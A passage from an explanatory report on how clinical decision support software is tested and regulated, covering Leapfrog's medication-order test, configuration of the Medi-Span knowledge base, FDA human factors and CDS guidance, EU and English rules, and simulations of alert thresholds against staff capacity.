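| Excessive dose | Ten times the proper dose of digoxin, a heart drug | 88% for single doses, 88% for daily doses |
| Wrong route | Hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, into a vein | 94% |
| Laboratory result | Nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, in severe kidney failure | 52% |
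| Monitoring | Warfarin, which should prompt a blood-clotting test | 33% |
| Diagnosis | A non-selective beta-blocker for a patient with asthma | 32% |
| Age | Diazepam, a sedative, for a patient over 65 | 31% |
| Excessive alerts | Two blood pressure drugs that are safe enough together to need no warning | Not part of the overall score |

### Scoring, and how Leapfrog discourages cheating

The overall score is a simple proportion:

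score = correct responses ÷ (all scored test orders − orders for drugs that the hospital's system does not offer)

Suppose a test has 40 scored orders, four of them for drugs that the prescriber cannot order in any form. The hospital excludes those four, and if its system responds correctly to 24 of the other 36, it scores 67%. It must count an order as a failure, not exclude it, if its software lacks the relevant kind of warning.

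Under the Leapfrog Group's *The Leapfrog Hospital Survey Scoring Algorithms* (2026), a hospital gets the best test rating if it handles at least 60% of test orders correctly. With that rating, it earns the top of four public grades if it also enters at least 75% of its real inpatient drug orders by computer, although Leapfrog states the goal as 85%. A hospital that enters 85% by computer but handles only 40–49% of test orders correctly still receives the second-best grade. A hospital can also earn the top grade when its system misses a potentially fatal test order, although Leapfrog lists such orders in the hospital's private results. These rules are better suited to comparing hospitals nationally than to supporting a governance claim that allows no failures, such as "the system blocks fatal overdoses".

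The scores are also less precise than they look. A hospital has to test at least 20 orders, half of the total, so the full test has about 40. If those were a simple random sample of dangerous orders, a system that catches 65% of such orders would score below the 60% mark about one time in five. Scores for single categories, with perhaps five orders each, are much less reliable.

Hospitals have a reason to want a good result. The Leapfrog Group's *2026 Hospital Safety Grade Methodology Changes* (2025) gives the order-entry measure an estimated 6.3% of the weight in each hospital's letter grade. Because hospitals test themselves, Leapfrog takes several precautions against cheating. It randomly assembles a slightly different test of similar difficulty for each hospital from a larger bank of orders. After finishing one test, a hospital must wait 120 days before taking another. The results identify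 the potentially fatal orders that drew no warning, but not the other dangerous orders the system missed, because the bank is small enough for hospitals to learn the answers.

Each test also contains control orders that should not trigger a warning in any hospital. These expose teams that report a warning for every order. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on control orders or run out of time. Those hospitals make up less than 1% of participants each year.

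The "excessive alerts" orders test whether a system warns too often. They are drug combinations with a minor interaction that some systems flag but, in the experts' view, should not. In the 2017 test, hospitals received a separate score for these orders that did not affect the overall result (Holmgren and Bates, 2021, *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*). The 2026 rules count them towards the overall score, but the penalty for flagging them is small. If five of 40 orders are excessive-alert orders, a system that warns about all five and about every dangerous order scores 87.5%.

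### Fifteen years of results

Classen, Holmgren and colleagues found that average scores rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, based on 8,657 tests at 2,314 hospitals. They classed checks on allergies, routes, interactions, duplicated treatment and single doses as basic, and the average score for these rose from 69.8% to 85.6%. The average for advanced checks, which cover daily doses, monitoring, and whether a drug suits the patient's age, diagnosis and laboratory results, rose from 29.6% to 46.1%. Daily dosing was the only advanced category in which hospitals did about as well as on the basic ones.

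These averages come from different groups of hospitals, since 157 took the test in 2009 and 1,812 in 2018. The researchers also kept the better result when a hospital took the test twice in a year. They suspect that hospitals that volunteer for the test care more about safety than others do, in which case the true national average would be lower.

Some hospitals may leave duplicate-drug warnings off because they expect the pharmacist to notice the duplicate. But the scenarios come from cases in which patients suffered harm even though a pharmacist had reviewed the order.

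Publishing the results seems to prompt hospitals to improve. In 2017, a score of 50% or more earned the best public rating. Holmgren and Bates compared hospitals just below that line with hospitals just above it, which were probably similar in other respects. Those just below improved by 8.4 percentage points more the following year, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 16.8. The researchers found no sign that these hospitals improved by adding needless alerts. The gain was clear only in basic checks, which may be easier to switch on within a year. The estimated gain in advanced checks was 6.2 points, but it was too imprecise to show whether they had improved.

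More recent scores average about 75%, and hospitals still do worse on the advanced checks. They often fail to catch drugs that would harm a fetus, doses too high for a patient with poor kidney function, and doses that are unsafe given a recent blood level of the drug. Leapfrog has reorganised the test since 2019 and dropped allergy warnings because nearly every hospital passed them, so the newer averages are not strictly comparable with the older ones.

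### One product, as designed and as configured

Hospitals score very differently even though they can buy much the same software. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) studied Medi-Span, a commercial drug knowledge base. Such a knowledge base holds the rules for when a warning should appear, and a hospital connects it to its record system.

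The researchers randomly chose one hospital that had used Medi-Span in the 2018 test. They ran the orders from that hospital's version of the test through Medi-Span, outside any hospital's record system and with every alert switched on. They then compared the result with the scores of hospitals that used Medi-Span in practice. They excluded laboratory and monitoring orders from both sets of scores because the company could not test those functions this way.

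| Category | Medi-Span, every alert on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Duplicated treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Daily dose | 100% | 80.4% |
| Single dose | 100% | 80.6% |
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| **Overall** | **94%** | **65.7%** |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81.2% |

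Individual hospitals scored between 24.2% and 100% overall in 2018. Across the 358 hospitals that used the product at some point from 2017 to 2019, the average rose from 61.1% to 68.8%.

Hospitals can change the product, for example by hiding interactions below a chosen severity, setting how far a dose may exceed the recommended amount before a warning appears, or switching off duplicate warnings for whole classes of drug. In every category, at least one hospital scored 0%. Co and colleagues take this as a sign that some hospitals had switched off a type of warning or that it was not working. This explanation is convincing for allergies, where nearly all the other hospitals passed, but in a category where the average was 22%, a hospital could also score zero because it happened to receive a few difficult orders.

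The exception was orders to give a drug by the wrong route. Medi-Span missed half of these because the company had not written rules for some unlikely situations, and it is now adding those rules. Local changes can make a product safer as well as less safe. Many hospitals prevent wrong-route errors without a warning, by removing the dangerous option from the ordering screen. For example, some let doctors order the cancer drug vincristine only for injection into a vein, because injecting it into the fluid around the spine can be fatal.

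The brand of record system made almost no difference to scores. A statistical model using characteristics such as the hospital's size explained 3.6% of the variation, and adding the brand raised this to 3.7%. More than three-quarters of the hospitals used the same brand, which limited how much of the variation brand could explain, but scores at those hospitals ranged from 24.2% to 100%. The earlier national study covered many more brands and attributed 9.9% of the variation to them. It found at least one hospital with a perfect score for each of the leading brands.

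The Medi-Span study has five authors. Two work for Wolters Kluwer, which makes the product, and a third, Classen, helped to develop the Leapfrog test. The conclusion that the product performs well and that hospitals should switch on more of it is in the company's interest. However, the hospitals' scores came from Leapfrog's test, and the paper reports the category in which the product did badly. A more practical limitation is that the 94% comes from one version of the test. If that version had 33 scored orders, the product missed only two, and a different selection of orders could have moved the score by several points. That is still small compared with the 28-point gap between the product and the average hospital.

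The researchers inferred the role of configuration, since they did not inspect the hospitals' settings. The best support for their view comes from a preliminary study of the 2024 test, which looked at groups of hospitals under common ownership that shared both a record system and a knowledge base. Scores ranged from 69% to 93% in one group of 17 hospitals and from 26% to 89% in another group of 16. Leapfrog already requires every hospital to take its own test, even when it uses the same system as its sister hospitals.

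A vendor's test therefore does not validate a hospital's configuration. The antibiotic dosing tool described earlier might correctly reject an out-of-date kidney test in the vendor's demonstration but accept it at a hospital whose laboratory system sends the time of the report instead of the time of the blood draw. Only a test in the hospital's own system would reveal this fault, and an upgrade could reintroduce it. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues advise hospitals to repeat such tests at least once a year or after upgrades.

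Co and colleagues expect even wider variation from AI tools, whose performance can change with local data and drift over time. They recommend testing these tools in a similar way at least once a year. In 2026, Leapfrog began requiring participating hospitals to answer questions about their use of AI in managing medicines (*Summary of Changes to the 2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey*, 2026). It does not grade the answers, but it plans to study whether the AI products affect test scores.

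### What a high score leaves out

The test measures whether a warning appears, not whether a doctor heeds it, although an earlier study did link higher scores with less preventable harm from drugs. The prescriber in the test has studied the categories and been told to record every warning. At one teaching hospital, however, doctors overrode nearly three-quarters of medication alerts, according to Healthcare Dive. PSNet notes that most overrides of warnings about kidney function or age were inappropriate. Those are among the warnings that hospitals most often lack, so switching them on could raise a hospital's score much more than it protects patients.

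In the Leapfrog test, a coloured flag that doctors rarely notice earns the same credit as a pop-up. Leapfrog's expert panel has concluded that non-interruptive alerts have become less effective at drawing attention to dangerous orders, and Leapfrog is preparing new expectations for the 2027 test.

The score also does not reflect whether a warning is too forceful. The Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) recommends hard stops only for the few orders that are never justified. It gives warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the pair in the Philadelphia trial, as an example of a combination that needs an alert but not a hard stop. Yet the near-hard stop that delayed treatment in that trial would have earned as much credit as an ordinary warning, because the test ends once the prescriber has recorded the system's response.

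Test patients also have more accurate records than real ones. Medi-Span includes warnings about drugs that harm a fetus, but most hospitals struggle to keep an accurate record of which patients are pregnant. In the test, staff enter each patient's pregnancy status by hand, so a warning that works in the test can still fail to appear for a pregnant patient whose record is out of date.

The largest omission in the Medi-Span comparison is the number of needless alerts. Co and colleagues do not report how many the product produces with everything switched on, and needless alerts did not lower the overall score in that version of the test. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose doctors at a hospital place 10,000 drug orders a week, of which 100 are dangerous:

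| | Selected alerts on | Every alert on |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders that trigger a warning | 66 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Harmless orders that trigger a warning | 198 of 9,900 (2%) | 990 of 9,900 (10%) |
| Share of warnings that are justified | 25% | 9% |

With every alert on, the system flags 28 more dangerous orders each week but also gives 792 more needless warnings, about 28 for each additional dangerous order. If doctors then heeded only half of the justified warnings, down from three-quarters, the hospital's score would rise even though they would act on 47 justified warnings a week instead of about 50.

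Co and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians will tolerate more alerts only if vendors make them more specific. A hospital can estimate the burden of the additional alerts itself by running them silently for a month and asking pharmacists to judge a sample.

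## Regulators and simulated use, 2016 to 2026

The Leapfrog test is voluntary for hospitals and ends before anyone acts on a warning. Regulators of medical devices also have to consider how people use a device, because one that works as designed can still harm a patient if its user misreads it. In February 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how manufacturers should test for this in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. The guidance covers all kinds of devices, including software, but it is not binding, so a manufacturer may choose another approach that satisfies the law.

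### From risk analysis to a final test

The manufacturer starts with a use-related risk analysis, which lists the mistakes people might make with the device and the harm that could follow. Risk normally combines probability and severity, but FDA puts more weight on severity. Manufacturers can rarely estimate how often people will make a mistake, and they cannot anticipate many mistakes until they watch someone use the device. FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it at all, could cause serious harm.

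By this definition, reviewing a recommendation can be a critical task. If the maker of the antibiotic dosing tool relies on a pharmacist to catch wrong doses, the test has to include some wrong doses to show whether pharmacists catch them, and not only that they can operate the screen.

During design, the manufacturer runs formative tests to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. The tests can be informal, with a mock-up instead of a finished product and employees as participants. FDA prefers manufacturers to remove a hazard by changing the design or, failing that, to add a protective measure such as an alert. Instructions and training come last because people forget them.

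The final stage is the human factors validation test. Participants who represent the real users perform every critical task with the final design, under realistic conditions. Unlike the nurses in the Veterans study, they are not allowed to think aloud, because people do not normally work that way. They receive only the training that real users would get, then wait at least an hour before the test, since people forget some of what they learn. The testers decide beforehand what counts as success. They also record "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake but corrects it in time, and interview each participant afterwards.

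FDA sets no numerical pass mark. The manufacturer has to find the cause of every error that could do serious harm, then either correct the design or show that further improvement is impractical and the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. FDA accepts a promise to add training only if new data show that the training works, and it does not accept a promise to fix the fault in the next version. In one of its hypothetical examples, a user ignores a genuine overheating warning because the device has given so many false alarms, and the first remedy FDA lists is to reduce them.

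The international standard IEC 62366-1, from 2015, also sets out a usability engineering process for medical devices. Johner Institute, a device regulation consultancy, lists it among the standards that FDA recognises. Manufacturers who follow it still need to check FDA's expectations, such as using participants who live in the United States.

### What 15 users can reveal

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they perform different tasks or differ in ways likely to affect how they use the device. If prescribers, pharmacists and nurses use a dosing tool differently, the recommended minimum is 45 participants.

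The formula given earlier for five nurses also applies here. If 10% of users make a particular error, the chance that it appears at least once among 15 participants is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79

or 79%. The table gives the chance for other errors and group sizes.

| Share of users who make the error | 5 participants | 15 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99.5% | More than 99.9% |
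| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

Even if none of the 15 participants makes a given error, its true rate could be as high as 18% (the upper 95% confidence bound). If prescribers, pharmacists and nurses are each prone to a different error, and 10% of each group makes it, a test with 15 participants from each group has only about a 50% chance of revealing all three errors.

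FDA bases its recommendation on a 2003 experiment in which Faulkner tested a piece of software on 60 people. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average but sometimes only 55%. The 97% figure looks better than 79% because it averages all the known problems, including those that most users run into. It also leaves out any problem that none of the 60 people encountered.

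The FDA acknowledges that no formula gives the correct sample size and describes 15 participants as a practical minimum. The test is meant to find faults and their causes, not to measure how often errors happen. It could therefore support a claim that pharmacists understand why the tool has referred a case to them, but not a claim that they catch 95% of wrong doses.

### Which decision support counts as a device

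The 2016 guidance applies only to medical devices, and much CDS is not legally a device. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded software that meets four conditions, which Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out in an FDA webinar:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results or clinical guidelines.
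3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these conditions is a device. FDA's current guidance, issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January, lists software that warns about drug interactions and allergies as an example of what can meet all four. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device, and so is software that makes recommendations to patients instead of professionals.

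A tool that offers only one recommendation fails the third condition, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can avoid enforcement, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical. This makes the dosing tool hard to classify, since it might be used for both a routine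 infection and septic shock on the same day.

Developers do not generally have to prove by testing that clinicians can review a recommendation. FDA recommends that they identify the intended users and the data the software needs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and show the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases" but does not specify which. A tool with full explanations could therefore meet the condition even if clinicians never opened them. In the Melbourne cancer study, most of the GPs did not open the explanations.

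The FDA's concern about urgent decisions is based on automation bias, for which it cites only a 2004 aerospace conference paper. Better evidence exists, including the chest X-ray experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which incorrect advice misled students who were not working under emergency conditions.

### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them during use. SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* quotes the abilities overseers need, which are to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". According to the compliance website SAIG, deployers such as hospitals must assign competent, trained people to oversee the system.

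The ability to stop the system is easier to test than awareness of automation bias. A tester can press the stop button and time how long the system takes to reach a safe state, although somebody first has to define that state. A questionnaire can show that a radiologist knows the term "automation bias", but testers have to plant errors to find out whether that knowledge helps.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a lack of clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers understand a system well enough. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures defined in advance, but Article 14 doesn't specify how well an overseer must perform. Technical standards should eventually give providers a way to demonstrate compliance, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI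 Act* (2026) explains that a recent delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them.

That delay came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the EU published on 24 July. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage of patients. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply regardless.

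The requirements for medical devices could still change before 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a political agreement to limit the Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones. Separately, the European Commission (2025) proposed revising the device rules and the list of product laws on which the Act builds.

### The English safety standards

In England, the health service gives duties to both the manufacturer of the software and the organisation that uses it. The manufacturer follows a standard called DCB0129, and the hospital or clinic follows DCB0160. Both standards date from 2009, and their current versions date from 2018. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that each party must carry out a risk assessment.

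NHS England asks suppliers to show that a product meets DCB0129 by providing a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report (*Clinical Safety*). The hazard log records the ways the software could harm patients and what the manufacturer has done about them. The safety case report gives the argument and evidence that the software is safe enough to use. Manufacturers must also appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who reviews the risks and signs off the product.

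The standards do not prescribe a simulated-use test. NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* states that users are responsible for how they meet the requirements. If the dosing tool's hazard log lists an out-of-date kidney test, running the 23-hour and 25-hour scenarios at the hospital would be good evidence that the safeguard works there, but the hospital could support its case in another way.

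These standards are also less binding in law than NHS bodies suggest when they call them "mandatory", as they often do. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. The law has allowed new standards to impose a duty to comply since July 2025, and to extend that duty to IT suppliers since February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers. Its consultation on the revisions closed on 11 September 2026, and the 2018 version of DCB0160 was still listed as active while the consultation was open.

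### What the Coalition for Health AI measures

In its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) recommends ten methods for evaluating AI-enabled CDS. It specifies whether each method is for the developer, the organisation that installs the tool, or both, and whether it is suitable before launch, after launch, or both.

Four of the methods assess usefulness: the time clinicians take to complete a task, agreement with guidelines and evidence, detection of clinical risks, and the rate of invented content together with response time. Three test for differences in performance between patient groups or between hospitals. The other three concern safety.

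Only some have numerical targets. For example, CHAI suggests that at least 90% of outputs should agree with specialty guidelines, that every citation should be verifiable, and that accuracy should differ by no more than about 5–10% between sites.

The safety methods are less demanding than their names imply. In the "human-in-the-loop evaluation", clinicians grade answers for qualities such as correctness and potential harm. The method was used earlier to grade 426 answers from a medical search tool. It measures the quality of the answers but does not test whether a busy clinician would notice a bad one.

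Another method is to measure, after launch, how often clinicians reject or change a tool's advice for safety reasons. A low rate could mean that the advice is safe or that clinicians are missing its mistakes. If two tools each give 1,000 recommendations and clinicians catch ten dangerous ones from each, both have a rate of 1%, even if the first tool gave 50 dangerous recommendations and the second gave only ten.

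Of CHAI's ten methods, the "stress and adversarial" evaluation is the closest to scenario-based testing. The organisation installing the tool gives it incomplete, confusing or deliberately misleading inputs and checks whether it refuses, asks for clarification or produces harmful advice. CHAI sets no benchmark for this test and lists the supporting literature as "TBD". None of the ten methods measures before launch whether clinicians reject wrong advice.

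### Who tests the installed tool

| Rules or framework | Claim | Evidence | Who tests the local installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA human factors guidance | Intended users can use the final design without serious errors | A validation test, usually with at least 15 people per group | Nobody specified; the manufacturer tests the final design |
| FDA guidance on non-device CDS | Clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation | Labelling and on-screen information, with usability tests in some cases | Nobody specified |
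| AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand, override and stop the system | Design features for oversight; technical standards are still to come | Hospitals assign trained overseers, but Article 14 sets no local test |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | The manufacturer and the hospital have managed the clinical risks | Risk assessments and safety documents, with no prescribed test method | The hospital assesses its own installation |
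| CHAI framework | The tool is useful, fair, safe and transparent | Ten recommended methods, some with numerical targets | The hospital alone for two methods, and jointly with the developer for eight |

The gap in the FDA guidance matters because hospitals configure software differently. If a hospital moved the explanation of the dosing tool's referrals to a second screen, its pharmacists would be using an interface that nobody had validated.

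### Whether to make the tests binding

In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety specialists who work with the English standards. All of them supported mandatory risk management. They thought voluntary compliance would be inadequate and existing checks on compliance were too weak. However, they were discussing risk management in general and did not specifically endorse simulated-use tests.

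US law's treatment of reviewable software is a more direct argument for such tests. Developers can avoid the device rules partly on the grounds that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, but developers seldom have to test whether clinicians can do so. A small simulation could check this by giving clinicians several recommendations, some with a flaw in the stated basis, and counting how many flaws they find.

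Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky, who said the EU's delayed timetable encourages companies to launch risky systems before binding rules apply. This is a serious concern for hospitals because older systems are exempt and hospitals may keep software for many years.

Others think the existing demands are excessive. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA's commissioner said the agency's 2026 guidance was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". NHS England also acknowledges in its consultation that small, innovative companies may find the English standards particularly hard to meet.

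The time needed for validation depends heavily on how often a tool changes. If each of the dosing tool's 45 participants spends 90 to 120 minutes in a session, as the Veterans nurses did, one validation test takes 68 to 90 hours of clinicians' time, plus recruitment and analysis. That may be reasonable for a single test, but repeating the whole test after monthly updates would take 810 to 1,080 hours a year. FDA allows manufacturers to retest only what a change affects, but with a language model it can be difficult to tell which behaviour an update has not changed.

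A manufacturer could also pass a binding test through good paperwork, because it writes the scenarios and recruits the participants, and so can choose easy cases and unusually careful users. It can also attribute errors to artificial test conditions, although FDA warns that many such explanations may mean the test needs repeating. FDA encourages manufacturers to submit the test plan for comment before testing, which should help. An independent bank of scenarios that manufacturers cannot see in advance, like Leapfrog's, would make it harder to choose easy cases.

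The English focus groups favoured stricter requirements for higher-risk products, which would leave simple tools with lighter ones. The short, voluntary Leapfrog test is widely used, which suggests that local testing may be manageable for the products that need it. Testing clinicians as well as the software would take longer, but a hospital could limit this to the few safeguards that depend on its own staff and settings.

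## Computer models of thresholds and staff capacity, 2023 to 2026

A safeguard that depends on staff can fail because there are too few of them. The antibiotic dosing tool described earlier sends every dose above 2,000 mg to a pharmacist. A software test can show that doses on each side of this limit go to the right place, but the limit also determines how much work the pharmacist has. Lowering the limit would send the pharmacist more of the incorrect doses but also many more correct ones, and orders in the queue would wait longer.

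In the earlier example, one pharmacist who took six minutes over each review could not keep up with twelve high doses an hour. A standard formula from queueing theory shows that waits become long well before that point. If the pharmacist does nothing else, the number of reviews they can finish in an hour, μ, is 10. If λ cases arrive per hour at random times, and the length of a review varies in the way the simplest queueing model assumes, the average wait in hours before a review begins is

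wait = λ ÷ [μ × (μ − λ)]

| Cases per hour | Share of the pharmacist's time in use | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes |

Going from eight cases an hour to nine more than doubles the wait, even though the pharmacist still has some spare time.

Measures of accuracy don't account for staff capacity. The most common one for risk scores is the AUC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the review threshold or the number of staff, so a hospital can't use it to choose a threshold. Two hospitals with the same tool and similar patients may need different thresholds because one has more pharmacists.

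### A simulated clinic, step by step

The formula covers one reviewer under constant conditions. When several staff members handle a patient's care, researchers usually use discrete-event simulation, a computer model that follows individual patients through events such as arriving, joining a queue and seeing a doctor. The program keeps a clock and records who is busy. If three doses reach the pharmacist at 09:00, 09:01 and 09:02, and each review takes six minutes, the third review starts at 09:12, after a ten-minute wait. The pharmacist may then have nothing to review from 09:18 until 10:00, so an average of three cases an hour would not show that wait.

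Michael Wornow and colleagues at Stanford published a reusable program for such simulations in *APLUS* (2023). They first applied it to peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs. About half of people with the disease have no symptoms, so doctors often miss it. Stanford had three models that estimate a patient's risk from their medical record, with AUCs of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.81.

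APLUS's *Tutorial (PAD)* sets out the simulation in full. The patients are rows in a data file, unlike the talking patients in newer simulations that use language models. In the version where doctors receive the alerts, each patient goes through these steps:

1. **Arrival.** About 35 patients visit the clinic each day. The program draws them at random from 4,452 patients whose diagnoses and risk scores it already has.
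2. **Scoring.** If the patient's risk score is at least 0.5, an alert appears in the record. Otherwise the patient goes untreated.
3. **Response.** The doctor reads the alert with a probability of 0.8, then orders a test with a probability of 0.95. The test, called the ankle-brachial index, compares blood pressure in the ankle and the arm.
4. **Referral.** A result above 0.9 counts as normal. The doctor prescribes medication if it is between 0.8 and 0.9, and refers the patient to a specialist if it is lower. Of the patients referred, 80% go on to seek an appointment.
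5. **Queue.** The specialist sees two patients a day on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Anyone who doesn't get a place tries again the next day, and gives up after 30 days.
6. **Outcome.** The patient ends up with surgery, medication or no treatment, and the program records how good that outcome is for someone in their condition.

With these probabilities, 61% of the flagged patients who need a specialist join the queue (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8). If doctors read 40% of alerts instead of 80%, 30% do. The specialist has six places a week for a clinic with about 245 visits.

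The values for the last step come from clinicians and an earlier cost-effectiveness study. Each is a multiplier on the patient's remaining years of life, to allow for their quality:

| | Untreated | Medication | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Moderate disease | 0.85 | 0.9 | Not applicable |
| Severe disease | 0.6 | Not applicable | 0.68 |

Medication raises the value for someone with moderate disease by 0.05 and lowers it by the same amount for a healthy person, so one unnecessary prescription cancels the benefit of one correct one. The program repeats the steps for 500 simulated days, then starts again with a different threshold, alert-reading rate or number of appointments.

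### Nurses with a list, or doctors with an alert

*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) reports how Stanford Health Care used the simulation to choose between two workflows. In one, doctors received an alert during the visit, as above. In the other, a central team of nurses reviewed the day's risk scores and chose patients to follow up.

Benefit was measured as a percentage of what the model would achieve with unlimited staff, with 0% meaning that nobody was flagged. When the specialist could see two patients a day, the benefit of the nurse-driven workflow stopped rising once the nurses could follow up about three patients a day. More nurses would only have lengthened the specialist's queue. If the nurses always took the patients with the highest scores first, the choice between the three risk models made little difference, despite the large gap between their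 AUCs.

In the doctor-driven workflow, the most accurate model did better than flagging every patient only if doctors read more than 40% of the alerts. When doctors ignore most alerts, too few patients reach the specialist to fill the available places, so sending more alerts helps, even if they are inaccurate. Accuracy starts to matter when patients compete for places.

The team then compared the two workflows, with a specialist who could see five patients a day. The nurse-driven workflow did better when doctors ignored many alerts, even with few nurses. However, part of this advantage came from Callahan and colleagues' assumptions that doctors ignore alerts at random and that nurses never ignore a score. They acknowledge that nurses may have alert fatigue too.

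The simulation was part of a wider assessment that also covered ethics and finance. The team recommended going ahead with the screening tool, provided that the hospital developed a suitable staffing plan. The tool was one of two projects out of six that had moved towards implementation. Under the technical plan, Stanford would install a random forest, the second most accurate model, instead of the deep learning model that did best in the simulation, so the headline results were not for the model it planned to use.

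The financial projections also conflicted with the simulation. Projected profit rose when the model flagged more patients, and a significant part of the expected margin came from tests on patients it had flagged wrongly. A hospital that sets its threshold by revenue may therefore flag more patients than one that sets it by benefit to patients. The team warned that insurers might object.

Other researchers have since planned to use APLUS. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a 2026 study protocol, includes a simulation of how much a tool for finding people with this connective-tissue disorder could achieve with the specialists available.

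### Taking the top eight

A hospital can avoid choosing a threshold if staff work down a ranked list. *Beyond predictive metrics* reports a simulation of this approach at a University of California, Los Angeles, hospital, using more than 19,000 admissions from 2017 and 2018. In the simulation, a nurse practitioner visited up to eight surgical patients a day, starting with those at the highest predicted risk of returning through the emergency department.

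The most accurate of four prediction models had an AUC of 0.85 and prevented the most readmissions. The other three had similar AUCs, between 0.71 and 0.74, but one prevented up to 1.8 times as many readmissions as the other two. That model's predictions were available on the day of surgery. The other two, the widely used LACE and HOSPITAL scores, were available only on the day of discharge, and many patients had left by the nurse practitioner's next working day.

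Staffing also changed how much a more accurate model helped. The best model prevented three times as many readmissions as HOSPITAL if the nurse practitioner worked only on Mondays, and 1.5 times as many with a five-day week. If the nurse practitioner could see everyone, the choice of model would make no difference.

A ranked list works only if someone looks at all the day's patients together. The hospital still needs a threshold for alerts that appear during a consultation, because the doctor has to respond before the rest of the day's patients have arrived.

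### When requests compete for places

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, worked out what the best threshold is when places are limited and people don't always respond to a flag. Their model has five quantities:

- N is the number of people the tool scores.
- p₀ is the probability that someone requests the service without a flag.
- Δ is the increase in that probability when the tool flags them.
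- M is the capacity, the number of requests that staff can serve.
- τ is the threshold. The tool flags the top 1 − τ of people, so a threshold of 0.6 flags the top 40%.

The "request" can come from a patient who books a screening appointment or from a clinician who decides to check on a patient. On average,

requests = N × [p₀ + Δ × (1 − τ)]

If there are more requests than places, the model allocates the places at random, roughly as a first-come, first-served appointment system would. Each person also has a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that they need treatment. The aim is to maximise the total value of the people served.

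In one example, 100 people have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the tool ranks them perfectly. The probability that a person requests the service is 0.1 if the tool doesn't flag them (p₀) and 0.6 if it does, an increase of 0.5 (Δ).

If the tool flags the top 40%, the 40 flagged people make 24 requests with an average value of 0.8, and the other 60 make six with an average of 0.3. With 40 places, staff can serve all 30 requests, for a total value of 24 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.3 = 21, but ten places stay empty. If the tool flags the top 60%, the 60 flagged people make 36 requests with an average value of 0.7, and the other 40 make four with an average of 0.2. These requests fill every place and raise the total value to 26.

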